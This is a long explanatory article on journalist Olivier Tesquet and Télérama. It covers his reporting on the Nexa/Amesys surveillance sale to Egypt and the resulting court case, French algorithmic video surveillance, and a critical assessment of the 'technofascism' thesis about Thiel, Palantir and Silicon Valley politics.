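# Olivier Tesquet and Télérama on Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance and Silicon Valley

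## Who is Olivier Tesquet, and what does Télérama publish about technology?

Olivier Tesquet is a French journalist who writes about surveillance, digital technology and the politics of Silicon Valley. He works on the investigations desk of Télérama, a weekly culture and broadcasting magazine, and specialises in the effects of technology on society. He and the journalist Nastasia Hadjadji wrote *Apocalypse Nerds* (2025), a book about the technology investors, executives and ideologues around Donald Trump.

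### The magazine

The Christian journalist Georges Montaron founded Télérama in 1947. The name is a contraction of *télévision, radio, cinéma*, and television and radio listings are still the core of the magazine. It also publishes long features and reviews of films, plays, music and books.

Télérama belongs to Groupe Le Monde, the company behind the daily *Le Monde*. *Groupe Le Monde* (2025), an ownership chart by the French media-watch site OJIM, places it under a subsidiary called Malesherbes Publications, next to the Christian titles *La Vie* and *Prier*. The telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and the banker Matthieu Pigasse run the holding company that controls the group. A separate block of shareholders, which brings together the associations of journalists and staff at the group's titles, has 25.4%. In April 2024 Niel turned his own press holding into an endowment fund, with the stated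 aim of protecting the newspaper's independence. OJIM is skeptical and titles its page "the appearance of independence". So a reporter who writes critically about technology fortunes works for a group in which a telecoms billionaire has a large say, though an ownership chart can't show whether this has ever affected an article.

Télérama's latest circulation figure is 424,874 copies, for 2023, which OJIM credits to the ACPM, the body that certifies French press sales. That is more than a third below the roughly 665,000 copies of twenty years earlier. Circulation has probably fallen further since, because French magazines as a whole lost another 3.0% in 2025, according to ACPM's *Déclaration sur l’honneur OJD 2025* (2026).

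Readership figures for Télérama are far larger because they count people, several of whom may share a copy, and some also include website visitors. *One Next 2025 S2* (2025), a summary of the national readership survey by the advertising sales house 366, gives 1.74 million readers for a print issue. The broadest measure counts anyone who read the magazine on paper or online in the past 30 days. 366's *One Next + Global 2026 S1* (2026) puts that figure at 6.5 million people, or 11.9% of the population surveyed. By that measure, Télérama was the fourth-largest television magazine brand in France, far behind Télé Loisirs with 20.8 million. Its website and apps averaged 14.7 million visits a month in 2025, compared with 34.4 million for the daily *Libération*, according to ACPM's *Bilan numérique 2025*.

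Télérama is a listings magazine, but it has had reporters on its staff for decades, which partly explains why it employs investigative reporters. Mediapart's *Antoine Perraud*, a staff biography on the French investigative news site, describes a journalist who was both critic and senior reporter at Télérama from 1987 to 2006. Perraud was known there for bringing the American columnist David Brooks's word "bobo", for bourgeois bohemian, into French in 2000. The magazine may have moved into technology because the television set it was founded to write about now shares the living room with voice assistants and social networks, whose makers collect data on their users.

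### Tesquet's work

Tesquet's interest in surveillance goes back to about 2009. In *À la trace*, Tesquet (2019) wrote that he had spent ten years trying to map surveillance's new territories, which he observed "while living in them". He addressed the book to people who think they have nothing to hide. The French defence ministry's digital library has a catalogue entry for it.

Three of his books bear on surveillance and Silicon Valley:

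- *À la trace* (Premier Parallèle, 2019, with another printing in 2020) is an investigation of everyday surveillance, from smart cameras in Xinjiang to Facebook profiles.
- *État d'urgence technologique* (Premier Parallèle, 2021) is about the surveillance business during the Covid-19 pandemic.
- *Apocalypse Nerds* (Éditions Divergences, September 2025), written with Hadjadji, argues that "technofascists" have taken power in the United States.

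Hadjadji came to the third book from covering the political economy of digital technology, and her first book was about cryptocurrencies. In *L’avenir du technofascisme*, an interview with the online review La Grande Conversation, Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) trace their collaboration partly to that earlier work, because several of the investors who promoted crypto also figure in the story of the technology right. They say the book's title refers to the film *Apocalypse Now* and to the horsemen of the apocalypse, their image for a group of entrepreneurs, financiers and ideologues who want to build post-democratic regimes. They wanted to correct the picture of Silicon Valley as uniformly progressive, and they acknowledge that Sylvie Laurent's short book *La Contre-révolution californienne* had already traced the links between the industry and reactionary thinkers.

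The book has also reached people who follow technology professionally. Trench Tech (2025), a French podcast on technology and ethics, recorded an episode with both authors on 4 September 2025, and its presenters adopted the book's vocabulary, writing that technofascism "is no longer a hypothesis". The hosts were sympathetic, so their endorsement shouldn't count as independent support for the thesis.

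Two small publishers brought out the books, and the interviews appeared outside Télérama, so the arguments in them are Tesquet's, or his and Hadjadji's together, rather than the magazine's. The books and interviews don't show what Télérama itself has printed about AI.

### Four terms

Arguments about the politics of Silicon Valley lean on four terms that are easy to run together.

**Transhumanism** is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. The writer Ozy Brennan's examples in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* include living indefinitely, gaining new senses such as echolocation, and rivalling John von Neumann's mathematical ability.

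**Longtermism** is the view that improving the long-run future is *a* key moral priority of our time. Slate's *The Philosopher With Silicon Valley's Ear*, a podcast episode with the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a similar definition. Because the long-run future is only one key priority, someone can hold the view and still give great weight to people alive today. MacAskill starts from the idea that the future could be very big, in which case most of the people our choices affect have not been born yet. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, presents the doctrine as a demand for faster growth and more powerful AI, even if they require great sacrifices. The definition doesn't require this, and a longtermist who thought advanced AI was likely to end badly would have reason to want it developed more slowly.

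An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the concept in the early 2000s. Longtermists care a great deal about existential risk because extinction would eliminate the large future humanity might otherwise have. People who aren't longtermists can also have reason to worry, since a catastrophe that caused extinction would kill everyone now living.

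**Libertarianism** holds that individual liberty and free markets should order society, with the state kept small or abolished. Hadjadji and Tesquet think French commentators stopped at roughly this definition because France lacks a libertarian tradition, and so missed how the American movement changed. By their account, the movement was politically marginal and needed allies, and in the 1980s and 1990s part of it allied with the paleoconservatives, on the right of the Republican Party. That alliance produced **paleolibertarianism**, which kept the belief in a spontaneous market order and added a belief in social hierarchy. Hadjadji and Tesquet call the result segregationist, "not to say supremacist". The movement also moved its base from Washington think tanks to the southern states, particularly the Mises Institute in Alabama.

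Their main example is the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, whom they describe as a guiding figure for the blogger Curtis Yarvin. The two journalists correctly report his argument in *Democracy: The God That Failed* (2001) that a libertarian community would have to physically exclude people who promote ways of life at odds with it, and they quote his list: "environmentalists, communists or homosexuals". Their claim that Hoppe pleads for a return to a form of monarchy is less well supported. He ranks monarchy above democracy, but he says he is not a monarchist, and in the book he prefers a stateless order of private property.

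## What has Tesquet's reporting on surveillance found?

Tesquet's surveillance reporting has had its clearest consequences in the case of a French internet surveillance system sold to the Egyptian government of Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the general who had led a coup in 2013. Télérama published his investigation into the sale on 5 July 2017. Human rights groups filed a criminal complaint that November, and judges in Paris later charged the seller and four of its staff with complicity in torture. An appeal court then dismissed all the charges for lack of evidence but kept the judicial investigation open.

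### The sale to Egypt

The seller, Amesys, had signed a contract in 2007 to supply interception equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. It later became a subsidiary of the computer maker Bull. After the Wall Street Journal exposed the Libyan deal in 2011, the human rights federation FIDH and its French member, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), filed a complaint against the company. Judges were still investigating that deal when the Egyptian sale took place, which FIDH's *Sale of surveillance equipment to Egypt by French company Amesys* (2017) dates to March 2014. Tesquet found that Amesys had "changed its name and shareholder" to do business with the new Egyptian authorities, and FIDH repeated this finding in *Sale of surveillance technology to Egypt*, its announcement of the complaint.

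The new name was Nexa Technologies. Nexa applied in France to export a system called Cerebro to AM Systems, a Dubai-based company in the same group. The equipment was officially for the United Arab Emirates, but its actual user was Egypt's military intelligence directorate. *Egypt* (2018), which the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies (CIHRS) produced with FIDH, LDH and the French Armaments Observatory, gives the fullest account of the deal and relies on Tesquet's articles for much of it.

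Nexa filed its export application in July 2014. Interception equipment counts as "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and a company needs a licence to sell listed dual-use goods outside the EU. According to Tesquet, officials stamped the form "not subject" instead of granting or refusing a licence. This meant they considered the product to be outside the control list, so Nexa was free to ship it. CIHRS and its partners call this legally incomprehensible, because France had brought internet interception equipment under export control the year before.

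How much the French state knew is less clear. FIDH wrote in 2017 that the sale had the authorities' "blessing". The stamp shows that officials saw the application and let it through, but not that they knew where the equipment would end up, and CIHRS and its partners themselves acknowledge that the Egyptian customer was concealed. Their evidence for a deliberate policy comes from one unnamed industry expert, who told the Armaments Observatory that France had encouraged Bull's engineers to set up in Abu Dhabi so that they could export what they liked without leaving a trail.

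### What Cerebro could do

An interception system of this type works roughly as follows:

1. Equipment on a telecoms network copies the traffic that passes through it. Engineers call this "passive" interception, because it installs nothing on anyone's phone or computer.
2. Software reads the addressing information on each packet of data and groups together the packets that belong to the same email, call or visit to a web page.
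3. The software files the results in a database.
4. An investigator enters an email address, a phone number or a keyword and gets back the matching communications, or follows a target's activity live.

According to CIHRS and its partners' summary of the company's technical documentation, AM Systems offered all of this for emails, text messages and voice. It also offered to extract metadata, which is information about a communication rather than its content, such as who wrote to whom, which sites a computer visited and when, and which phone numbers were in contact. Encryption can hide the text of a message from passive equipment, but it usually leaves visible which computers are communicating. A security service that wants to map a dissident's contacts may not need more than that.

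Nexa did not reply to the allegations in August 2017, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Non réponse d'Amesys* (2017), and its lawyer declined to comment on the charges in 2021. The company finally responded in May 2024, in a statement that the centre published as *Nexa Technologies' response* (2024). Nexa said that it had sold Egypt no spyware, only a passive system that extracted metadata, not content or precise geolocation. It said that the sale had gone through French export control and "was not denied", that the customer had removed the equipment around 2019, and that Nexa had ceased its activities in 2022. It also denied any part in the Libyan sale, which it attributed to Amesys.

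The statement about export control is narrowly accurate, since a form stamped "not subject" isn't a refusal. The claim about metadata is harder to reconcile with AM Systems' documentation, but that documentation describes what the company offered, and Egypt may have bought less. Only the contract's technical specifications or an inspection of the installed equipment would settle the question. The separation from Amesys looks slight, because former Amesys officials ran Nexa, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French technology firm Nexa indicted for complicity in torture and enforced disappearances* records.

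### The court case

In France, investigating judges can charge a suspect (*mise en examen*) while they are still gathering evidence, and they decide only after the investigation whether to order a trial. So the charges in this case were not a finding of guilt.

TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2024* (2024), a survey of prosecutions for international crimes, gives the chronology of the case. FIDH and LDH filed their complaint on 9 November 2017. In June and July 2021 the judges charged four Nexa executives and employees with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances, and a few months later they charged the company itself. On 14 December 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed all these charges for lack of sufficient evidence, but told the judges to keep investigating whether the use of Cerebro could be linked to the repression of opponents. The judges heard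 a key witness on that question in October 2023.

Nexa says the court dropped the charges because the system collected only metadata, had passed export control and was no longer in use. TRIAL International instead attributes the decision to the lack of a link between the equipment and the victims.

A month earlier the same court had upheld the charges against Amesys and two of its executives in the Libyan case, while dropping those against two employees. According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, six Libyan victims joined the proceedings, and in 2016 dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services came to light, reportedly showing that the regime used Amesys technology to track, arrest and torture opponents. The Egyptian case seems to lack such documents, which tend to surface after a regime falls, and Sisi is still in power. Egypt had also bought interception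 equipment from another French supplier, Ercom, and its affiliate Suneris, so even proof that an intercepted message had led to someone's arrest wouldn't prove that Cerebro had intercepted it.

TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) lists the Libyan investigation as complete, but whether Amesys and the two executives will stand trial is still undecided. After the 2022 ruling, LDH president Patrick Baudouin said it opened the way to France's first trial of a company for complicity in torture, FIDH reported. The 2026 review has no separate entry for the Egyptian case. The latest known step in the Egyptian case is the witness hearing of October 2023, and its current status is uncertain.

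LDH has sometimes claimed more than this record supports. In *A la trace* (2020), a book review in LDH's magazine Hommes & Libertés, LDH vice-president Maryse Artiguelong credits Tesquet with revealing the sales to Egypt and the use of the equipment to track and repress opponents. The sale is well documented, and Nexa doesn't deny it, but the court found insufficient evidence that Cerebro was used against particular people.

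The EU has since changed the export rules behind the "not subject" stamp. Companies must now seek a licence even for surveillance technology that isn't on the control list if it meets a broader definition based on potential harm, and governments must weigh the destination's human rights record, as Human Rights Watch (2026) explains. Halim (2026), in *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA*, still judges the EU's controls to be weak and the trade largely unchecked.

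### *À la trace*: surveillance that people stop noticing

Cerebro is a familiar kind of surveillance, in which a state secretly buys a machine to watch its opponents. *À la trace* is mostly about kinds that are harder to recognise. Tesquet argues that monitoring devices, including police cameras, voice assistants and social networks, have become so widespread that people no longer notice them. He also holds users partly responsible, as "consenting agents" of their own confinement who turn each experience into a signal that the devices can exploit.

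The book puts this in a long history, which Artiguelong's review summarises. French authorities tended to test identification on people with little power to object. From 1781 workers had to carry a booklet, and the police official Alphonse Bertillon later devised cards of body measurements to recognise repeat offenders. From 1912 itinerant people, Roma among them, had to carry an anthropometric identity booklet. In 1940 Philippe Pétain's government imposed an identity card on the whole population. But in the 1970s public opposition to Safari, a project to connect many government files, led to France's data protection law and to the CNIL, the authority that enforces it.

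One of the book's examples is the Cambridge Analytica affair. In 2014 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan got about 270,000 people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. Facebook at the time also let apps collect information about users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on as many as 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which estimated people's personalities from their Facebook likes, matched the estimates to voter records and offered campaigns a way to aim different advertisements at different voters.

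Artiguelong describes the outcome as the manipulation of citizens, notably in Donald Trump's election. The data harvesting is well established, but nobody has shown that the personality profiles changed many votes. The affair also doesn't fit well with the idea of consenting agents. The people who took the quiz had given some consent, but nearly everyone else in the data was there only because they were friends with someone who took it.

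### *État d'urgence technologique*: the pandemic as a market

Tesquet had hoped that *À la trace* was a complete map of surveillance tools. Within months, Covid-19 gave governments a new reason to use almost all of them. On the back cover of *État d'urgence technologique*, Tesquet (2021) describes firms that had been selling security turning to the tracking of "sick bodies", which he thinks is a stronger lever than the fight against terrorism. The crisis exposed these devices, legitimized them and made them ordinary faster. He suggests that we may have less to fear from "mass surveillance" than from a "massification of surveillance", which emphasizes the number of separate devices rather than one all-seeing system.

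Artiguelong's review of this book, in Droits & Libertés (2021), picks out several of the companies. NSO, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, supplied Israel's government with a tool for locating patients. Firms that make monitoring software profited from employers who wanted to watch staff working from home. The commercial gain is clearest with Palantir, the American data-analysis company, which charged the English health service a nominal £1 for its first pandemic work and led the consortium that won a £330 million contract there in 2023.

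The book's larger claim is that surveillance introduced in an emergency outlasts the emergency. French police drones are a good test of this, because the book discusses them and several years have passed. Paris police flew camera drones in the spring of 2020 to enforce the lockdown. That May the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered them to stop because no regulation authorised them to process the images. The CNIL reprimanded the interior ministry in January 2021, and the Constitutional Council struck down a first attempt to legalise their use a few months later. Parliament tried again, and a law of January 2022 allows the police to film from drones for a set list of purposes, including watching public gatherings.

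Police drones did stay in use, but this took a new law, with limits that had not existed when the first drones flew. France shut down its contact-tracing app in 2023. Tesquet's prediction therefore holds up better for tools the police already wanted than for tools meant only for the epidemic.

### Algorithmic cameras and facial recognition in France

The pandemic devices Tesquet listed included cameras that checked whether people wore masks and kept their distance. This is a form of algorithmic video surveillance, in which software analyses camera footage to flag people, objects or behaviour. France legalised it on a trial basis in May 2023, in a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The law did not allow facial recognition, but it let operators use the software at large events to look for eight things, including abandoned objects, fires, weapons, crowd surges and people entering closed areas.

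The security case rests on French cities having far more cameras than people to watch them. Software can alert an operator to one screen out of hundreds in time to prevent a crush, without identifying anyone, and the operator then decides what to do. The strength of this case depends heavily on how well the software works, which the official evaluation committee reported in early 2025 varied a great deal by task. The software detected people in closed areas fairly well but was much less reliable at detecting abandoned objects. Frequent false alarms weaken the case because each one takes up the attention that the software is supposed to save.

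Supporters also argue on economic grounds that France should back its own firms against Chinese and Israeli competitors. In *A Panopticon for All*, a review of Félix Tréguer's book *Technopolice*, Le Mauff presents this argument alongside Tréguer's objection that public research money and procurement have come to serve industrial ends. Tréguer, a researcher and activist, belongs to La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association that campaigns against these systems.

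The main objection is that the limits won't last. Le Mauff treats the Olympic trial as a textbook case of a "small steps" strategy, in which a government introduces a measure as an exception and then makes it ordinary. There is decent evidence for this. The French government has said it wants to make the tool permanent. The Constitutional Council struck down an extension of the trial in April 2025 because Parliament had attached it to an unrelated transport bill, and the government then put an extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. This doesn't prove that the next step will be facial recognition, which would need another change in the law.

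Facial recognition raises a different problem because its purpose is to identify people. Since 2012, French police have been able to compare a suspect's photograph with the pictures in the national criminal records file. The EU's AI Act restricts live recognition in public places but leaves exceptions for serious threats and certain searches. Tréguer argues that police practice already goes further than the law permits. He cites a research note from the gendarmerie officers' academy that lists the potential for "permanent and universal" identity checks as an advantage of the technology. Tréguer sees that potential as the danger, because he thinks people should be able to walk down a street without the police knowing who they are.

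Le Mauff is sympathetic to the book but finds one of its conclusions somewhat paradoxical. Tréguer concludes that this kind of policing tends towards totalitarianism, but to Le Mauff the state in question seems to be handing much of its power to private interests.

The most concrete harm in Tréguer's book involves a young Roma woman whom police arrested for shoplifting. Facial recognition software gave her a "69% similarity" to someone under an order to leave France, and she received a deportation order, although the two people did not look alike. The score is the software's measure of how close two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. In a file of millions of faces, the software will nearly always find somebody who scores fairly high. Anyone who had treated the match as a lead and compared the two photographs could have caught the mistake.

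## What do Tesquet and Hadjadji mean by technofascism, and does the case hold?

Hadjadji and Tesquet use "technofascism" to mean a combination of authoritarian libertarianism and a fascist-style exercise of state power, carried out through technology. They argue in *Apocalypse Nerds* that this has been happening in Washington since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Their case is fairly strong for the investor Peter Thiel and a few people around him, who have money, anti-democratic ideas and access to government. It is weaker as an account of who governs the United States, and some of their facts about their main example, the data-analysis company Palantir, need correcting.

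### The argument

In their January 2026 interview the two journalists set out the book's argument in roughly these steps:

1. Paleolibertarianism came to dominate the American libertarian movement.
2. Libertarianism was already the dominant politics of the technology elite, so as the movement radicalised, the elite's centre of gravity moved with it.
3. Trump's second administration took up practices that resemble those of historical fascism, which gave the radicalised libertarians an executive to work with.
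4. The two sides now weaken democratic institutions from within. Nobody has to overthrow a state if it can be hollowed out until it gives way, and private bodies can then compete to do what governments did.

The argument relies heavily on its least supported step, from the libertarian movement to the technology elite. Hadjadji and Tesquet say the shift happened "almost mechanically", but a change of position at the Mises Institute doesn't change what a chief executive believes. The evidence is better for Thiel, because of his links to the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, describes how Yarvin began attacking democracy online in 2007, under the name Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin wants a competent king to run the state as a chief executive runs a company. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible,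 and his venture fund later put money into Yarvin's software company. Vice-President JD Vance has also acknowledged Yarvin's influence. Few other technology executives have such well-documented links to these ideas.

Paleolibertarianism also doesn't explain the timing well, since it dates from around 1990 and most of the industry's leaders moved towards Trump only in 2024 or later. Kremers (2026), in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, makes a related objection to a German bestseller by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, which has a similar thesis. Mühlhoff lumps together the old internet libertarians and Yarvin's neoreactionaries, and Kremers replies that this doesn't explain why the elite is moving right. Business grievances explain the timing better. When the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz came out for Trump in July 2024, they complained about crypto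 regulation, possible limits on AI and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains.

### What would replace the state

Yarvin proposes a "patchwork" of small territories, each governed by a "sovereign corporation". Residents are customers, and they move elsewhere if they dislike the service. The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan has a similar plan for "network states", communities that form online and then acquire land.

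Hadjadji and Tesquet think the current enthusiasm for national sovereignty is only a transitional stage. Breaking up the European Union would leave separate nation-states that would have to compete with private rivals on tax, regulation and security. This seems to conflict with support for a strong president. Hadjadji and Tesquet answer that the technofascists want to get rid of redistribution but keep the state's repressive apparatus, which they would automate and privatise.

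The existing examples are small. Durand Folco cites Starbase, Texas, a settlement of about 300 people, most of them employees of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Residents voted in May 2025 to make it a municipality, which gives SpaceX a friendly town council, but Starbase is still subject to state and federal law. Trump proposed "Freedom Cities" on federal land in 2023. Hadjadji and Tesquet suggest that Greenland and Venezuela, where American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, might also provide land for them. They offered no statement or document from the administration, so this is a guess about its motives.

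The claim that the state is being hollowed out is better supported. AUBP's *How technofascists took power* (2025), the announcement of a talk by the two journalists in Geneva, describes a state that "reprograms itself like a start-up", which fairly describes what Musk's Department of Government Efficiency tried to do. Durand Folco sees that effort as Yarvin's "butterfly revolution", a plan to replace democratic government with total executive authority. The federal civilian workforce did shrink by roughly a tenth in 2025. But Musk left that May, and by November the department had ceased to exist as a central body. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also wanted deep cuts, for reasons unrelated to Yarvin, so the cuts alone don't show whose programme the administration was following.

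La Vie des idées (2026), reviewing Arnaud Miranda's book on the neoreactionaries, reports a more modest conclusion. The monarchical coup they hoped for hasn't happened, but Miranda argues that they have succeeded in helping to reshape the political space of democracies. The evidence supports this better than it supports a seizure of power.

### Rival factions and shared enemies

Trump's coalition contains people who want very different things. Hadjadji and Tesquet explain how it holds together using *Behemoth*, the German exile Franz Neumann's 1942 study of Nazi rule. Neumann argued that the Third Reich only looked monolithic. The party, the army, the civil service and big industry each had their own power and bargained with one another, and Hitler held the arrangement together. Hadjadji and Tesquet see Trump in that role, with Vance as the go-between for technology investors and the MAGA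 base. In their view, the factions share enemies rather than principles: democratic institutions, international law and multilateralism, and at rallies anyone from immigrants to Barack Obama.

Durand Folco disagrees, and says such a coalition can't exist without a common vision or story. But he describes two separate ideologies, a nationalist paleoconservatism for the populists and a neoreactionary faith in accelerating technology for the Silicon Valley elite. That looks closer to Hadjadji and Tesquet's account than to his own argument. He acknowledges that he did no field research, so his essay can't settle the matter.

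Jean-Louis Missika, one of the interviewers, objected that all power works through rival factions. He's right that factions alone prove little. Neumann's claim was more specific. He thought no law stood above the bargaining between factions in Nazi Germany, so it had stopped being a state. The United States in 2026 is not in that condition, since it held midterm elections in November and the president's party lost heavily.

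The comparison is more useful for asking which faction is winning. Hadjadji and Tesquet themselves said in January 2026 that national conservatives and "post-liberals" were now imposing their agenda. Immigration policy provides some evidence for this. Technology companies depend on H-1B visas to hire skilled foreign workers, and Musk defended the visas against Trump's nationalist supporters in late 2024. But in September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new ones. This is hard to reconcile with the book's subtitle, which translates as "how the techno-fascists took power".

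La Vie des idées also remarks on how fragmented the neoreactionaries are and how little their theories cohere. It reports Miranda's doubt that anyone but Trump could hold the wider far right together. If Miranda is right, the alliance may not survive Trump's departure. Tesquet would answer that incoherence doesn't matter to people who care about results, and he points to Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, whose list of patron saints includes an Italian futurist, the economist Friedrich Hayek and Andy Warhol.

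### The word "fascism"

Henri Verdier, the other interviewer, told the two journalists that he meets people who won't open the book because "fascist" in the title makes it sound like a militant tract. They replied that fascism is a process as well as a type of regime, and that circumstances can revive it in new, hybrid forms. They acknowledge that nobody in the administration claims the label. Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor make a similar argument in a book on "end times fascism". According to AlterNet's *Whispers of the Nerd Reich*, they see the present as an evolution of fascism rather than a repetition of it.

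Historians have treated fascism as a process before. Robert Paxton divides its development into stages, which means the word can apply before a dictatorship exists. But any hard-right government could then count as an early stage, so a process theory needs criteria that some of those governments would not meet.

Hadjadji and Tesquet's main criterion is palingenesis, the rebirth of a nation or political body through purification. They take the term from the British historian Roger Griffin, and find palingenesis in Trump's promise to restore America and in some transhumanist writing. But for Griffin, fascism is an *ultranationalist* myth of rebirth, and people who want corporate territories to make nation-states obsolete are not ultranationalists. The two journalists see this difficulty and reply that these territories also select their members. They coin the word "Grokgemeinschaft", from Musk's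 chatbot Grok and the Nazi *Volksgemeinschaft*, for a society of engineers sorted by performance. Such a society would be hierarchical and undemocratic, but not nationalist. Griffin's definition therefore fits the populist half of the coalition better than the technological half.

The "techno" half of the word has critics too. *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, an essay on the artist Grégory Chatonsky's website, warns that some critics of technofascism end up denouncing technology in general instead of analysing particular arrangements of power. The worry is reasonable, but Hadjadji and Tesquet mostly avoid the problem by writing about named owners and companies.

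### Palantir as a "theory of the state"

Tesquet's best example of such an arrangement is Palantir, which Thiel co-founded in 2003. It began from the idea that American intelligence had failed before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that a private firm could do better. Police forces, spy agencies and large companies now use its software to analyse their data. Tesquet argues that they become dependent on the firm because it sells the ability to make sense of data rather than the data itself.

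He goes further and says that Palantir "is a theory of the state". He means that the company is a working model of what its founders think a state should be, largely automated and built to make decisions without slow deliberation. He connects this with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933 and argued that politics rests on telling friend from enemy. Tesquet sees Palantir's software as constantly picking out enemies.

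He supports this with several facts, which vary in quality.

**The CIA remark.** Tesquet says that when a Reddit user asked whether Palantir was a subsidiary of the CIA, Thiel answered that the CIA was a subsidiary of Palantir. The exchange took place in 2014, but the word used was "front", and Thiel was joking in response to a hostile question. The CIA's investment fund, In-Q-Tel, did invest about $2 million in Palantir in its early years. The joke is weak evidence for the "deep conviction" Tesquet infers from it.

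Tesquet paraphrases Palantir as telling the New York police that they can end the contract, but that the firm will take its formula with it and leave them with data they can't use. BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that the police were replacing Palantir with their own system, and that the two sides disagreed over whether Palantir had to hand over its past analysis in a format the new system could read. The police kept their raw data. So they did depend on Palantir, and leaving was difficult, but they were able to leave.

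The strongest evidence is Palantir's work for ICE, the immigration agency. Palantir has built case-management software for ICE since 2014, and in April 2025 the agency added about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport first and track who has left. Tesquet says ICE has delegated the naming of targets and the operational decision to an algorithmic infrastructure. The system does rank people, and a high ranking can have serious consequences, but government employees set the priorities and make the arrests.

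Tesquet thinks the name of what he calls Palantir's latest tool, "Ontology", betrays an ambition to rewrite the world in a proprietary language. But Ontology has been part of Palantir's software for years, and computer scientists have long used the word for any formal model of the things in a database and their relations. Palantir's turns a customer's scattered tables into linked objects, such as a person, a vehicle and an address. That is powerful in the hands of a police force, but the name is little evidence of the ambition Tesquet describes.

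Palantir says it is not a data company, but licenses software to customers who control their data and decide how to use it. In June 2025, it denied that it was building a master database on Americans. This is a fair description of the contracts, but it doesn't address the worry about dependence, since a customer can own its data and still struggle to work without Palantir's tools. Palantir can influence governments, but it also depends on them for revenue, over half of which came from governments in 2024.

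Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, also puts Palantir at the centre of technofascism, but adds two qualifications that Tesquet's account needs. First, administrations of both parties built up the tools of surveillance and deportation, many of which existed before the present far right came to power. Second, Palantir's martial language is partly a sales pitch. Its 2025 recruitment posters on elite campuses announced "a moment of reckoning" for the West, and Toscano notes that the company's market value is out of proportion to its revenue and depends partly on such talk. Critics who treat every slogan as doctrine may therefore be helping Palantir to promote itself.

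### Reading Thiel's portfolio as a manifesto

To get around this problem, Tesquet recommends reading an investor's portfolio, above all Thiel's, as a political manifesto. He counts political donations as part of the portfolio. He thinks journalists have focused too much on Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist and too little on his recent investment in General Matter, a uranium enrichment company.

Thiel's main political spending over the past decade gives the method something to work on:

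- In 2016 he gave $1.25 million to support Trump.
- In 2021 and 2022 he gave a total of $15 million to a group backing Vance for the Senate in Ohio, and a similar amount for Blake Masters in Arizona, who lost.
- In 2025 he gave about $850,000 to help Republicans keep the House of Representatives.
- In December 2025 he gave $3 million to a business group that opposed California's proposed tax on billionaires.

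The money for Vance fits Tesquet's reading best. Vance had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and $15 million is an enormous sum for one donor to spend on a Senate candidate. Tesquet calls Vance Thiel's political "fabrication", but Trump's endorsement shortly before the primary probably mattered at least as much. Thiel's most recent gifts look more ordinary, since a billionaire can oppose a tax on billionaires out of self-interest, without any theory of the state. Barrett (2026), in *Thinking About the ‘Tech Fascists’ and What to Do About Them*, cites these gifts as a sign that Thiel hasn't given up on politics, despite his professed wish to escape it. Thiel also sat out the 2024 presidential race as a donor, which is odd if his donations are meant to advance a political program.

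The financial half of the portfolio has a selection problem. In 2008 Thiel gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to found communities at sea, and this is hard to explain except by belief. But his venture fund also backed Airbnb and Spotify. Anyone can assemble a manifesto by choosing only the holdings that fit. The method would be more convincing if it covered the whole portfolio, or predicted what Thiel would buy next. Tesquet also mentions the bunker that Thiel "had built" in New Zealand. Thiel bought a large estate there, but in 2022 the local council refused permission for the lodge he planned on it.

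### Conviction or business

Hadjadji and Tesquet emphasise ideology throughout the book, but in the interview one of them offers what they call a "more Marxist" reading. On this reading, the biblical language hides the pursuit of profit: Thiel wants to advance the companies he has invested in, and Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft want a share of the defence budget. Both readings can be true, but they predict different behaviour if the ideology starts to cost them money, since believers would keep to it and opportunists would change sides.

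Missika pressed this point, saying that Thiel and Andreessen were a minority in Silicon Valley, that the others had joined Trump out of pragmatism, and that they would adapt if the Democrats won the midterms. FUHEM's *El auge de los tecnotiranos* (2026) agrees that the industry backed Trump largely out of opportunism, appeasement or fear, though it argues that a much older culture of racial hierarchy and militarism laid the ground for the turn. Tesquet largely conceded Missika's point, noting that Trump's nationalist allies distrust Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg as opportunists but regard Thiel and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, as committed.

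That concession limits technofascism to a faction. The French sociologist Irénée Régnauld, who cites *Apocalypse Nerds* in *La sommation technologique* (La Fabrique, 2026), likewise writes that tech is not a homogeneous ideological bloc. He adds that focusing on American billionaires lets the French believe the problem comes from elsewhere. This only qualifies the argument, because he thinks a techno-reactionary movement is taking root in France too. Hors Série's *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), which presents an interview with him, names the billionaire Pierre-Édouard Stérin as part of it. Hadjadji and Tesquet also discuss Stérin, and point out that French law stops him from funding candidates as Thiel does, so he pays for training and networks instead.

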